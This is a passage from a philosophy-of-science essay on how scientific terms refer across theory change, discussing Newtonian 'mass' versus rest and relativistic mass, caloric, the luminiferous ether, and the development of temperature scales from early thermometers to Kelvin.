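$v$ is the body's speed relative to the observer and $c$ is the speed of light. At the earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second, relativistic mass exceeds rest mass by about 5 parts in a billion. For an observer at rest relative to the sun, this makes the moon's relativistic mass about 370 billion tonnes greater than its rest mass, but nobody can measure the moon's mass nearly that precisely. At 0.6 times the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so the difference is 25 per cent.

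### Field's argument

Hartry Field's argument in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* has five premises:

1. Newtonian physicists held both that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity and that its mass is the same for every observer.
2. In relativity theory, momentum is $\gamma mv$. The claim about momentum is therefore true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass.
3. Rest mass is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass is not. The claim about observers is therefore true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass.
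4. Nothing in the way Newtonian physicists used the word gave one of these claims priority over the other.
5. Much of what they said about mass was true, so the word did not refer to nothing.

Field concludes that there is no fact about which quantity Newton's "mass" referred to. In his terms, it partially denoted both and fully denoted neither. Kuhn thought that the word's referent had changed, whereas Field thinks that its reference became more definite. Physicists now have two terms, each denoting one of the quantities that "mass" partially denoted. Field thinks science often progresses in this way.

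Partial denotation differs from ambiguity. If a physicist uses "mass" for rest mass in one lecture and for relativistic mass in another, the word is ambiguous, but each use refers to one quantity. Field holds that every Newtonian use was divided between the two, unlike Priestley's uses of "dephlogisticated air" on Kitcher's account. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reference* (1998) describes Field's view as less sweeping than W. V. Quine's. Quine thought that even a word people use whenever they see a rabbit might refer to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Field's view applies only to particular words, and he needs the details of relativity theory to argue for it.

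### Truth without a single referent

Field also has to explain how a sentence can be true if one of its words has no definite referent. He interprets "mass" as each quantity in turn, keeping the same interpretation throughout the sentence. The sentence is true if it is true under both interpretations, false if it is false under both, and otherwise neither.

Suppose a Newtonian puts an object on a pan balance and reports that its mass is between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms. Even for an observer at rest relative to the sun, the object's two masses differ by only about 6 micrograms, so if the weighing was accurate, the report is true of both. Another of Field's examples is the claim that a body with greater mass takes more force to accelerate steadily from one velocity to another, which is also true of both quantities.

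"Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false, because it is true of relativistic mass but not of rest mass. The same goes for "mass is the same for every observer", which is true only of rest mass. But if we join the two sentences with "and", the result is false, because one half is false whichever quantity "mass" stands for. It is odd that a sentence can be false when neither half is, but this suits Field's purpose, because Newtonian physicists were wrong to believe both claims even though we can't say which was the mistake. If "mass" could stand for relativistic mass in the first half and rest mass in the second, the whole sentence would be true and they would have made no mistake.

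Papineau objected in 1979 that Field also expects many current scientific terms to be indeterminate. "Rest mass" may be one of them, in which case we could not be sure that even the report about the pan balance was simply true. There are already signs that the reference of "rest mass" could divide. Duerr and Pitts (2026), in *From Mass to Energy-Momentum*, argue that in relativistic field theory, energy and momentum together replace mass as the fundamental notion. A system's rest energy (its energy as measured by someone moving with it) takes over some but not all of the roles of mass. But Field's rule allows more than two candidates, so if "rest mass" turns out to cover five quantities that all agree with the balance to within a few micrograms, the report is still true.

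The rule works well for "mass" because both candidates exist, which is not true for "dephlogisticated air". Thorsteinsson (2017) argues in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential* that McLeish's development of Field's idea leads to a deeply confused semantics.

### Other things Newtonians believed about mass

Newtonian physicists believed more about mass than the two claims in Field's argument. Fleisner (2012), in *La referencia del término de magnitud física "masa"*, lists nine descriptions that they associated with the word. Some of these, and some related beliefs, also distinguish between the two quantities:

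| Newtonian belief | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass is the same for every observer | true | false |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| The masses of the parts add up to the mass of the whole | false | true |
| Force is mass times acceleration | false | true only if the force is at right angles to the motion |
| Heating a body does not change its mass | false | false |

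Rest masses do not add up. Suppose that two lumps of clay, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram, collide head-on, each moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, and stick together. Before the collision, their rest masses total 2 kilograms, but each has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms, which makes 2.5 kilograms in total. The combined lump is at rest and no energy has escaped, so its rest mass and its relativistic mass are both 2.5 kilograms. Physics Today's *Whence the Force of F = ma* asks how Lavoisier's experiments could have supported the conservation of mass when it "isn't really true". Chemical reactions release so little energy that his scales could not have detected the change in mass.

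*Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) accepts that relativistic mass is additive and rest mass is not, but still takes Newton to have referred to rest mass. On this view, Newton was wrong about additivity. That is possible, but on a simple count, relativistic mass fits slightly more of the beliefs in the table.

The belief that force is mass times acceleration raises a further problem. A force along the direction of motion equals $\gamma^3 m$ times the acceleration, and a force at right angles to it equals $\gamma m$ times the acceleration. Petkov notes in *On Relativistic Mass* that Einstein defined separate masses for the two directions in 1905. The quantity $\gamma^3 m$ also agrees with Newton's mass at low speeds, and it makes the belief true of a body speeding up in a straight line. Unless Field has a reason to exclude it, the reference of "mass" was divided between at least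 three quantities.

Newton's own definition of mass does not settle which quantity the word referred to. He defined mass as the quantity of matter, calculated by multiplying density by volume. Fleisner points out that this requires density to mean something like the number of atoms in a given volume. According to relativity, a body moving at 0.6 times the speed of light is shorter by a factor of 1.25 and its atoms are packed more closely by the same factor, so the product does not change. This is evidence that "mass" referred to rest mass, since moving a body does not add matter to it. But heating a kilogram of water from freezing to boiling increases its rest mass by about 5 nanograms without adding matter, so rest mass is not strictly a quantity of matter. Fleisner also finds it hard to identify an event in which someone first introduced the word "mass", so we have no original sample to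 examine, as the causal theory of reference would require.

### Earman and Fine's reply

John Earman and Arthur Fine answered Field in a short 1977 paper, *Against Indeterminacy*. They allowed that a word could in principle refer partially but denied that "mass" did. In *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, Rivadulla (2004) quotes their claim that there is strong evidence that the Newtonian term "has the same denotation as the relativistic term 'proper mass'", which is another name for rest mass. Earman and Fine also denied that "mass" is ambiguous in modern physics, since they thought it now refers only to rest mass.

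Rivadulla agrees that the reference of "mass" stayed the same, and he supports this with the four-dimensional form of relativity theory, which treats energy and momentum as parts of a single quantity. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about a body's energy $E$ and its momentum $p$, but they all get the same value for

$$m^2c^2 = \left(\frac{E}{c}\right)^2 - p^2.$$

For a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at $0.6c$, $E/c$ is $1.25c$ and $p$ is $0.75c$. The difference between their squares is $c^2$, so $m$ is 1, as it is for an observer travelling with the body. Rivadulla concludes that mass is an intrinsic property of a body in both theories.

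This does not yet answer Field, whose third premise already says that rest mass is the same for every observer. A defender of rest mass must also account for momentum. In the four-dimensional theory, momentum is rest mass times a different kind of velocity, $\gamma v$, which is the distance a body covers divided by the time that passes on a clock moving with it. For a body moving at $0.6c$, $\gamma v$ is $0.75c$. If Newton's "velocity" referred to $\gamma v$, then momentum is rest mass times velocity, and rest mass satisfies both claims in Field's argument.

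But Newtonian physicists timed planets and cannonballs with their own clocks, not with clocks that travelled on them, so ordinary velocity seems a better referent for their word "velocity". One could reply that they had no reason to distinguish the two velocities, since they thought time was the same for everyone. In that case the reference of "velocity" was also divided between two quantities, and we have spread the indeterminacy to another word instead of removing it.

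The low-speed approximation also does not decide between the two quantities. University of Stuttgart's *Lecture 10* observes that relativistic momentum approaches $mv$ at low speeds and infers that $m$ must be the mass of Newtonian mechanics. But $\gamma m$ also approaches $m$ at low speeds.

### Whether present usage is evidence about Newton

Most physicists now use "mass" to mean rest mass. The physicist Lev Okun wrote in 1989 that there is only one mass in physics and that it does not depend on the observer. Einstein wrote in a letter of 1948 that one cannot give a clear definition of relativistic mass and that it is better to use only rest mass. (Petkov points out that the usual English translation overstates Einstein's opposition, partly by translating the German word for "besides" as "instead of".)

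Scientists' reactions to a new theory were useful evidence of what "atom" referred to, but some physicists who lived through the change from Newtonian to relativistic mechanics preferred relativistic mass. According to Rivadulla, Okun traced the idea that mass increases with speed to Lorentz in 1899, and blamed its persistence on Wolfgang Pauli's 1921 textbook. As late as 1962, the physicist Max Born wrote that a body's mass would become infinite at the speed of light. Physicists later came to prefer rest mass, but apparently not because they had learned anything new about Newton's usage.

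No experiment forced the change. Rivadulla notes that the equation physicists used to interpret the bending of fast electron beams does not need to include a variable mass. It doesn't need to include a constant one either, because the experiments measure momentum, $\gamma mv$, and physicists can attach the γ to either the mass or the velocity.

Physicists who disagree about the word argue mostly about clarity and teaching. *Relativistic mass and modern physics* (2011) allows a name for $\gamma m$ if it helps students, but *The Concept of Mass in the Einstein Year* describes those who still use relativistic mass as infected by a virus. Rivadulla rejects the extra terms as redundant. *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability* (2018) argues that focusing on mass cannot settle whether Newtonian mechanics is a limiting case of relativity theory.

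Modern textbooks have good reasons to use "mass" for rest mass, but those reasons are weak evidence about what Newton meant. His phrase "quantity of matter" is better evidence for rest mass, though additivity favors relativistic mass. Earman and Fine may be right that rest mass is the better candidate, but the evidence does not seem strong enough to show that Newtonian physicists were referring to it rather than to relativistic mass.

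### Breaking the tie

The two mappings do equally well on what Newtonian physicists measured. Both reproduce every measurement of a slow body to well within its error, and they give different results only at speeds nobody had studied. This is consistent with Schurz's theorem, which makes the modern counterpart of an old expression unique only within the range where the old theory succeeded.

We could try to break the tie by including general beliefs. As with "atom", each word takes 10 bits and each belief that the mapping makes false takes 20. In today's vocabulary, rest mass is called "mass", which is one word, while "relativistic mass" is two. If we count only the two claims in Field's argument, mapping Newton's "mass" to rest mass takes 30 bits and mapping it to relativistic mass takes 40. In a textbook that uses "mass" for $\gamma m$ and "rest mass" for $m$, the totals are reversed. If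 we also count the belief that masses add up, relativistic mass is the simpler mapping even in today's vocabulary, at 40 bits against 50 for rest mass.

If we always chose the shorter mapping, the answer would therefore depend on the textbook and on which beliefs we included. Whatever the answer, we would be attributing to Newtonian physicists a decision they never made and had no reason to make. Someone who has to keep using the word for fast particles may find a tie-breaker useful, but the choice is then their own.

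Reporting both mappings would be better. De Blanc's procedure did something similar when it divided the new middle location in the corridor between two old ones, but its probabilities could be misleading here. Giving each quantity a probability of one half would suggest that Newton meant one of them and we do not know which, but if Field is right, there is nothing more to know. We can still say that a Newtonian's report of a weighing was true, because it is true under both mappings.

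## Caloric and the luminiferous ether

"Caloric" and "ether" are harder to classify than "mass", which has two good candidates for its referent, or "phlogiston", which has none. Caloric and the ether each have a modern counterpart that does much of what the old substance was supposed to do, yet physicists dropped both words.

In 1787, Lavoisier and his colleagues gave the name "caloric" to the supposed matter of heat. They thought it was an elastic fluid whose particles repel one another and attract the particles of ordinary matter. As Schurz and Votsis point out, this accounted for thermal expansion, because adding caloric to a body increased the repulsion inside it and pushed its boundaries outwards. The theory also explained the Scottish chemist Joseph Black's discovery that melting ice takes in heat without getting warmer. Black said that the heat became latent, meaning that a thermometer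 could not detect it, and was released when the water froze.

If caloric is never created or destroyed, one can track how much of it moves from one body to another. A kilogram of water at 80 °C, poured over a kilogram of ice at 0 °C, gives two kilograms of water at almost exactly 0 °C. The hot water loses just enough caloric to melt the ice.

### Laplace and the speed of sound

The theory's most impressive success concerned sound. A sound wave is a series of compressions, and its speed $v$ depends on how much the pressure $p$ rises when the density $\rho$ does, according to $v^2 = dp/d\rho$. Newton used Boyle's law, that pressure is proportional to density at a constant temperature, which gives $v = \sqrt{p/\rho}$. For air at 0 °C and normal pressure,

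$$v = \sqrt{\frac{101{,}300}{1.293}} \approx 280 \text{ metres per second}.$$

The measured speed of sound is about 331 m/s. According to *A Brief History of the Speed of Sound* (Hannah, 2006), Newton had less accurate data and got about 295 m/s, which was also too low.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the difference in 1816. When air warms at constant pressure, argued Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, only part of the caloric raises its temperature. The rest becomes latent as the air expands, and comes out again when something compresses the air. A sound wave compresses air too quickly for this heat to escape, so the air gets warmer and its pressure rises more than Boyle's law allows. Laplace concluded that one should multiply Newton's speed by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the specific heat of air at constant pressure divided by its specific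 heat at constant volume. MathPages' *The Speed of Sound* derives the same factor without caloric, from the fact that pressure varies as $\rho^\gamma$ when no heat escapes. For air $\gamma$ is about 1.4, so

$$v = \sqrt{1.4 \times \frac{101{,}300}{1.293}} \approx 331 \text{ metres per second}.$$

Laplace calculated $\gamma$ indirectly from an experiment by the physicists La Roche and Bérard. They cooled two equal volumes of air by about 80 degrees, one at atmospheric pressure and the other at 1.36 times that pressure, and the denser air gave up 1.24 times as much heat. Assuming that the heat in a quantity of air at constant pressure is proportional to its volume, Laplace calculated that $\gamma$ was 0.36/0.24, or 1.5. At 6 °C this gives a speed of sound of about 346 metres per second (he printed 345.45). The observed speed was 337, and Newton's formula gave 282. The historian of science William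 Whewell wrote that more exact experiments later confirmed the correction.

Laplace was partly lucky. Warming a gram of air takes almost the same heat at either pressure, so the denser air should have given up about 1.36 times as much heat, not 1.24. With that figure, his method would have given a $\gamma$ of 0.36/0.36, or 1, which means no correction. His theorem was right, but his way of estimating $\gamma$ wrongly assumed that a body of air at a given pressure and volume contains a definite amount of heat.

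### Heat and work

That assumption failed once physicists accepted that heat and work can turn into each other. Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, reported in 1798 that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as horses turned the machinery. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. Warming a gram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.2 joules.

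Suppose 29 grams of air at 0 °C double in volume and end at 0 °C. If the air slowly pushes back a piston, it takes in about 1,570 joules of heat. If it rushes into an empty vessel instead, it takes in almost none. The two expansions have the same initial state and the same final state, so no single amount of caloric can be the amount that the expansion added. Heat is not conserved, and a body does not contain a fixed amount of it.

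When no work is done, however, the heat one body loses equals the heat another gains, which is all that the accounts for ice and water required. This suggests that "caloric" did refer to something, namely heat in cases where bodies exchange no work. Schurz and Votsis show how much of the theory carries over. Where caloric theorists said that more caloric meant more repulsion and a larger volume, we say that more kinetic energy means more internal pressure and a larger volume. Latent caloric corresponds to the potential energy molecules gain when their bonds break.

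But this reading leaves out sound. In a sound wave, neighbouring layers of air do work on each other and exchange almost no heat. Laplace held that the amount of caloric in each layer stays the same while the layer's temperature rises. The layer's energy increases as its neighbours squeeze it, so his claim is false of energy, but it is true of entropy, whose change physicists calculate by dividing the heat that enters a body by the body's absolute temperature.

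Entropy, in turn, is a worse match for caloric than heat is when hot and cold water mix. When a kilogram of water at 80 °C is mixed with a kilogram at 20 °C, the hot water loses 126 kilojoules of heat, which the cold water gains. The hot water's entropy falls by 372 joules per kelvin, but the cold water's rises by 408. No measurement possible at the time could distinguish Newton's two masses, whereas an experiment one could do in a kitchen distinguishes heat from entropy, since the cold water gains about 10 per cent more entropy than the hot water loses. This seems a better reason to say that "caloric" names nothing than the fact that heat isn't a fluid. We can still take a chemist's report of how much caloric melted a block of ice as a true report about heat, much as Kitcher did with Priestley's report about the mouse.

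### Why light seemed to need a medium

Sound needs air or some other material to travel through, and water waves need water. When experiments on interference and diffraction persuaded physicists that light is a wave, they assumed that light needed a material to travel through too. They called this material the luminiferous (light-bearing) ether and thought it had to fill the space between the stars.

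Maxwell also argued from energy. Light takes about eight minutes to arrive from the sun, and its energy must be somewhere in the meantime. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, quotes his conclusion that some "medium or substance" must hold the energy while it is on its way.

Fresnel used the ether to calculate how much light a surface reflects. Suppose that light strikes glass at an angle $i$ from the perpendicular and continues inside at an angle $t$, where $\sin i = n \sin t$ and $n$ is the refractive index. Suppose also that the ether vibrates parallel to the surface, with an amplitude of 1 in the incoming wave, $a$ in the reflected wave and $b$ in the glass. The ether must move by the same amount on both sides of the surface, so $1 + a = b$. Fresnel assumed that the ether in glass was denser than the ether outside but equally stiff. A wave of a given amplitude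 then carries energy in proportion to the refractive index, and therefore in inverse proportion to the sine of its angle. If no energy disappears at the surface,

$$(1-a^2)\,\frac{\cos i}{\sin i} = b^2\,\frac{\cos t}{\sin t}.$$

Replacing $b$ with $1+a$ and solving gives

$$a = -\frac{\sin(i-t)}{\sin(i+t)}.$$

For light that vibrates at right angles to this, the size of the reflected amplitude is $\tan(i-t)/\tan(i+t)$. For glass with a refractive index of 1.5, $i+t$ is 90° when the incoming angle is 56.3°. The denominator is then infinite, so the surface reflects none of this light. It still reflects about 15 per cent of the first kind, so all the reflected light vibrates in one direction.

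David Brewster had already found that angle by experiment, but the equations also led to a new prediction. Light that strikes the surface obliquely enough from inside the glass cannot get out, and for this case the equations give complex numbers. Fresnel interpreted these as shifts in the timing of the wave. He predicted that two such reflections at a suitable angle would turn light that vibrates along a line into light that vibrates in a circle, and he made a glass block that did this.

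### What Maxwell and Einstein kept

Maxwell's theory gives the same equations because it has a counterpart for each step of the calculation. The part of the electric field parallel to the surface is the same on both sides, energy is conserved, and a wave of a given field strength carries energy in proportion to the refractive index. One can replace "displacement of the ether" with "strength of the electric field" without changing the algebra, and the density and stiffness of the ether no longer appear.

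Maxwell still expected a mechanical medium to underlie the field. If this medium had a state of rest, the earth's motion through it should affect how long light takes to travel out and back. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves in different directions and recombined them to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. They expected the pattern to shift by 0.4 of a fringe as they turned the apparatus, but it shifted by less than 0.02.

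In special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, Maxwell's equations have the same form for all observers moving at constant velocity. The electromagnetic field still stores energy and transmits light at a finite speed, but there is no medium that a body could be at rest in.

The two words have done about equally well:

| | "Caloric", if it means heat | "Ether", if it means the electromagnetic field |
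|---|---|---|
| Still true | It passes from hot bodies to cold ones. It makes most bodies expand. It can melt ice without warming it. | It carries light as sideways vibrations. It takes time to do so. It holds energy in the space between bodies. |
| Now false | It is a fluid. Its particles repel one another. Nothing creates or destroys it. | It is a mechanical substance. It consists of particles. It has a state of rest. |

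At the rates used for "atom", mapping "caloric" to "heat" takes 70 bits, and mapping "ether" to "electromagnetic field" takes 80 because that name has two words. Mapping either word to nothing makes all six beliefs about it false and takes at least 120 bits. The simplest mapping therefore gives both words a referent. It will tend to do this for any word from a successful theory, since mapping the word to nothing means giving up true beliefs along with false ones. If "caloric" and "ether" referred to nothing, the proposal is wrong about both.

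### Reference by causal role

Hardin and Rosenberg thought realists could take a term to refer to whatever plays the causal role that scientists gave it. The electromagnetic field does what physicists thought the ether did, so on this view "ether" referred to the field all along. By the same reasoning, "caloric" could refer to the motion of molecules.

Laudan's objection that such a word could hardly fail to refer applies here too. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, agrees, and adds that a realist who claims only that "some aspect of reality, we know not what" prompted a word is defending very little. Cummiskey would add a metaphor to the causal link, so that a word refers if its cause is roughly like what the metaphor suggests. This doesn't clearly settle whether "caloric" refers, because we still say that heat flows, as a fluid does, but no longer think that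 the same amount must come out as went in.

Stanford argues that Hardin and Rosenberg's proposal would not help realists even if it were correct. Realists want us to trust current theories about electrons and fields. But if "ether" referred even though physicists were badly wrong about the ether, then "electron" may refer even though we are just as wrong about electrons. Stanford makes the same objection to Kitcher, who holds that Fresnel's "light wave" sometimes referred to electromagnetic waves, but referred to nothing when Fresnel meant vibrations of ether molecules. On Kitcher's account, Fresnel succeeded in referring exactly when he was not relying on his theory of the ether.

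None of this shows that Hardin and Rosenberg are wrong about what "ether" referred to, however little comfort their view gives a realist.

### Psillos's two verdicts

Psillos's requirement that a referent fit a core description is meant to avoid this problem. He thinks the core description of the ether was of a dynamical structure that carries light waves, and that it does not include the ether's mechanical nature. The electromagnetic field fits this description, so he holds that "ether" referred to the field.

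Psillos treats caloric differently. He argues that the caloric theory's successes did not depend on the belief that heat is a material fluid, so a realist need not worry that there is no such fluid. But he accepts that the ether hypothesis contributed to the wave theory's success, so he needs "ether" to refer. His opposite verdicts therefore come from what each hypothesis contributed to a theory's success, which is what matters for defending realism, and don't show that Lavoisier and Maxwell used their words differently.

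Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, disputes the history and argues that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. Laplace's work partly supports each side. His theorem about sound requires only that compression warms air and that the heat has no time to escape, and neither claim requires heat to be a fluid. But he explained the warming by latent caloric, and his value of 1.5 for $\gamma$ depended on treating heat as something that air contains in a definite amount. He later derived the pressure of a gas from the repulsion between particles of caloric, according to lecture notes from NYU. Whewell wrote in 1858 that this hypothesis rested entirely on heat being material and was inconsistent with any theory of heat as vibration.

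Stanford adds that the scientists' views of what was essential to their theories differed from Psillos's. Lavoisier wrote that it was difficult to conceive of the phenomena of heat without a real, material substance. Maxwell maintained that only a material substance could hold the energy of light. Stanford argues that if such able scientists misjudged which parts of their theories they needed, we can't be confident of judging ours any better.

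The evidence from Lavoisier is mixed, because he also wrote that we need not strictly suppose caloric is a real substance, only that some repulsive cause separates the particles of matter. Cañas (2025) argues in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement* that ordinary standards of historical accuracy can settle what Black and Lavoisier were committed to, against those who think the record is too flexible to decide between philosophers.

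Maxwell's remark is clearer, but it may not settle what "ether" meant. Someone who finds tracks in a field may insist that only a horse could have made them, but use the name "the visitor" for whatever made them. If a mule made the tracks, the name refers to the mule. Maxwell was certain that only a substance could carry light. If "ether" meant whatever carries light, he made the same kind of mistake, and the word could still refer to something. If it meant a substance that carries light, it referred to nothing. In his treatise, he seems hardly to have distinguished the two meanings.

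### Worrall and Rivat

John Worrall's structural realism does not require "ether" to refer. He holds that a successful theory's equations usually carry over, at least approximately, into its successor, and that we should believe in the structure they describe but not the theory's further claims about the nature of things. His main example is Fresnel's equations, and Schurz and Votsis argue similarly about caloric.

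Stanford replies that an equation can survive without describing anything basic. In 1897 Francis Galton proposed that each parent contributes a quarter of a person's heredity, each grandparent a sixteenth, and so on. His law still predicts averages correctly in some populations, but geneticists do not think inheritance divides into those fractions. Stemeroff (2022) quotes Psillos's related worry that scientists may keep old equations merely for practical reasons.

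Fresnel's equations seem to have survived for a better reason than Galton's, since every assumption needed to derive them has a counterpart in Maxwell's theory. Saatsi (2005) defends roughly this kind of realism, using the change from Fresnel's ether to Maxwell's field as a case study. He argues that we should believe in the properties that made a theory succeed, and that quite different things may have those properties. For example, a displaced ether and an electric field can each match across a boundary. Such shared properties explain Fresnel's success without implying that his "ether" referred to the field. As with "dephlogistication", the mapping that works best pairs whole expressions, such as "displacement of the ether", and we learn little from it about the noun "ether" itself.

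Rivat concludes that "ether" failed to refer, and that physicists could have seen this at the time. He takes the core description of Maxwell's ether to include a molecular structure that passes light along mechanically. No experiment could then reach distances short enough to test this, so physicists had no good reason to think that "ether" referred. They did have good reason to think that "light wave" referred, because the interference patterns were the same whatever medium they proposed. Rivat adds that without the mechanical properties, the core description fits too many things, including a background space-time that contains photons.

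This is a useful warning, and Rivat avoids Psillos's double standard by judging that "caloric" failed to refer too. But he takes the core description as given and derives his verdict from it. Fresnel's calculation used the ether's density and stiffness but did not involve molecules, and a physicist who thought of the ether only as whatever vibrates in a beam of light would have had a different core description.

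### Whether physicists had to drop the words

In *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, Myrvold (2019) asks what we might now say if physicists had kept the words "caloric" and "ether." He argues that keeping a word can hide a radical change of theory, and that dropping one can hide continuity.

If physicists had kept "caloric" as their word for heat, textbooks might say that Lavoisier studied caloric and wrongly took it for a fluid, just as they say that Dalton studied atoms and wrongly took them to be indivisible. Nothing Lavoisier did or meant would be different. So dropping the word is not, by itself, much evidence that it never referred to anything.

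Physicists could also drop the word easily. They already had "heat", and "caloric" would still have suggested a fluid that nobody could create or destroy. They kept "latent heat" and "heat capacity" because they had no handy replacements, though both phrases suggest that a body is a container with heat inside it. Chemists who gave up "atom", by contrast, would have needed a new word for the unit in all their formulas.

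"Ether" lasted longer. Lorentz gave up almost all of its mechanical properties but kept its state of rest, and went on using the word for years after 1905. In a 1920 lecture, Einstein said one could call the space of general relativity an ether, since it has physical properties of its own, as long as nobody thought of it as having parts that move. Kirwan, by contrast, gave up phlogiston once he stopped believing that metals contained it. So for at least some physicists, being a mechanical substance was not part of what "ether" meant.

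But in 1920 Einstein used "ether" to mean space-time, not the electromagnetic field. If his usage had caught on, we might now say that Maxwell's "ether" referred to space-time.

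## Temperature beyond the range of the first thermometers

Physicists kept the word "temperature" when they dropped "caloric", because people who thought heat was a fluid and people who thought it was motion had agreed about how hot a given tub of water was. But early thermometers worked only over a narrow range, while physicists now talk about the temperature of molten iron, of empty space and of atomic nuclei in a magnet. Either the word already covered these cases or scientists extended it to them.

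Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, dates the concept of temperature to the early seventeenth century, when people found that thermometer readings don't always match how hot or cold things feel. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo reported that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer. Metal and wood left out overnight have the same temperature, but the metal feels colder. Temperature is therefore only one of the things that make an object feel hot or cold, and Norsen thinks nobody could have separated it from the others without an instrument.

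### Choosing a thermometer

One can make a thermometer by marking the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then dividing the space between into equal degrees. Thermometers made this way with different liquids agree at the two marks but disagree in between. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a 2004 book by Chang, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one typically reads 44 and a water one 26.

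To find out which is right, we would need to know how each liquid's volume depends on temperature. But we can't test a law relating the two without already knowing the temperatures.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get round this by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give a mixture halfway between them, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. However, he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton argued from the caloric theory that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued from another version of the theory that they were cooler.

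The French physicist Victor Regnault avoided theories of heat as far as he could. In the 1840s he asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, since a type that gives the true temperature must at least do that. Mercury thermometers failed the test above 100 °C, because different kinds of glass expand by different amounts:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
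|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Regnault filled two air thermometers with air at different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to 340 °C. So he decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

This was a sensible choice, but agreement within a type does not prove that its readings are true. Regnault's sulphur dioxide thermometer read about 318 when the air thermometer read 321. Chang points out that if several types had passed the test but given different readings, the test could not have been used to choose between them.

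### Furnaces and frozen mercury

Mercury boils at 357 °C, far below the temperature of a potter's kiln, so Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much clay shrank in them. The Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) explains that he moulded pieces of clay to fit the wide end of a tapering gauge. After firing, a piece slid further along the gauge, and he read the temperature from a scale on the side.

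Wedgwood used a piece of silver to convert the 240 degrees of his clay scale to Fahrenheit, as he describes in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784). Between 50 °F and the boiling point of mercury, the silver expanded by one division of another gauge for about every 20 °F. He assumed it kept expanding at the same rate when red-hot. He then heated silver and clay together to two temperatures and found that one degree of the clay scale equalled 130 °F. The two temperatures were only four clay degrees apart, but he applied the result to all 240.

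Wedgwood found that silver melted at 28 degrees on his clay scale, which he converted to 4,717 °F. The modern value is 1,763 °F. His silver gauge was already wrong before he extended the scale, since his silver was still solid at what he took to be 1,890 °F, above its real melting point.

By "degrees of heat", Wedgwood seems to have meant temperature, which he got wrong, rather than whatever makes clay shrink. He wanted to extend Fahrenheit's scale upwards in one uniform series. He also put the melting point of copper below those of silver and gold, when copper melts at the highest temperature of the three. A difference in scale can't explain that mistake, because changing the scale can change the numbers but not their order.

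Extending the scale downwards caused a different problem. Teylers Museum quotes J. T. Desaguliers, who recommended mercury in 1744 partly because a French expedition to the Arctic Circle had found the spirit in its thermometers frozen. Mercury also freezes, at about −38 °F, and shrinks when it does. When experimenters in St Petersburg froze it in 1759, their thermometer readings fell to hundreds of degrees below zero.

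Most of that fall came from the mercury shrinking as it froze, not from a drop in temperature. Liquid mercury shrinks by about 0.01 per cent for each degree Fahrenheit it cools, and freezing shrinks it by roughly another 3.5 per cent, which looks like a drop of 350 degrees. Henry Cavendish proposed putting the thermometer inside a larger vessel of mercury and reading it while the outer mercury was starting to freeze. Thomas Hutchins tried this at Hudson's Bay, and the reading stayed near −39 °F.

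### Kelvin's two absolute scales

Regnault's standard still depended on the behaviour of air. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the efficiency of a perfect heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works, whether it uses steam, air or anything else. Kelvin defined his degrees so that a unit of heat passing through such an engine would do the same amount of work for each degree the temperature dropped, anywhere on the scale.

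This scale differed noticeably from the air thermometer's. According to NYU's notes on a later chapter of *Inventing Temperature*, 50 °C on the air thermometer was 53.3 on Kelvin's scale, and 200 °C was 180.4.

By 1854 James Joule had convinced Kelvin that an engine turns some of its heat into work. Kelvin now made the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

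$$\frac{T_1}{T_2}=\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}.$$

For example, an engine that takes in 1,000 joules of heat at the boiling point of water (373 kelvins) turns 268 joules into work and releases the other 732 at the freezing point (273 kelvins). The new scale agreed with the air thermometer to within about 0.04 degrees from 0 to 100 °C, and to within about 0.4 degrees at 300 °C.

Temperature on Kelvin's first scale is proportional to the logarithm of temperature on his second, apart from a constant. Both scales put bodies in the same order, but the first puts absolute zero at minus infinity. Norsen argues that the theory of engines doesn't favour either scale, since Kelvin could have chosen any formula he liked. He thinks Kelvin picked the second mainly because it matched the air thermometer.

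### When temperature is mean kinetic energy

By the 1860s physicists could also connect temperature with the motion of molecules. In a gas, the average energy that a molecule of mass $m$ has from moving about at speed $v$ is

$$\left\langle \tfrac12 mv^2\right\rangle=\tfrac32 kT,$$

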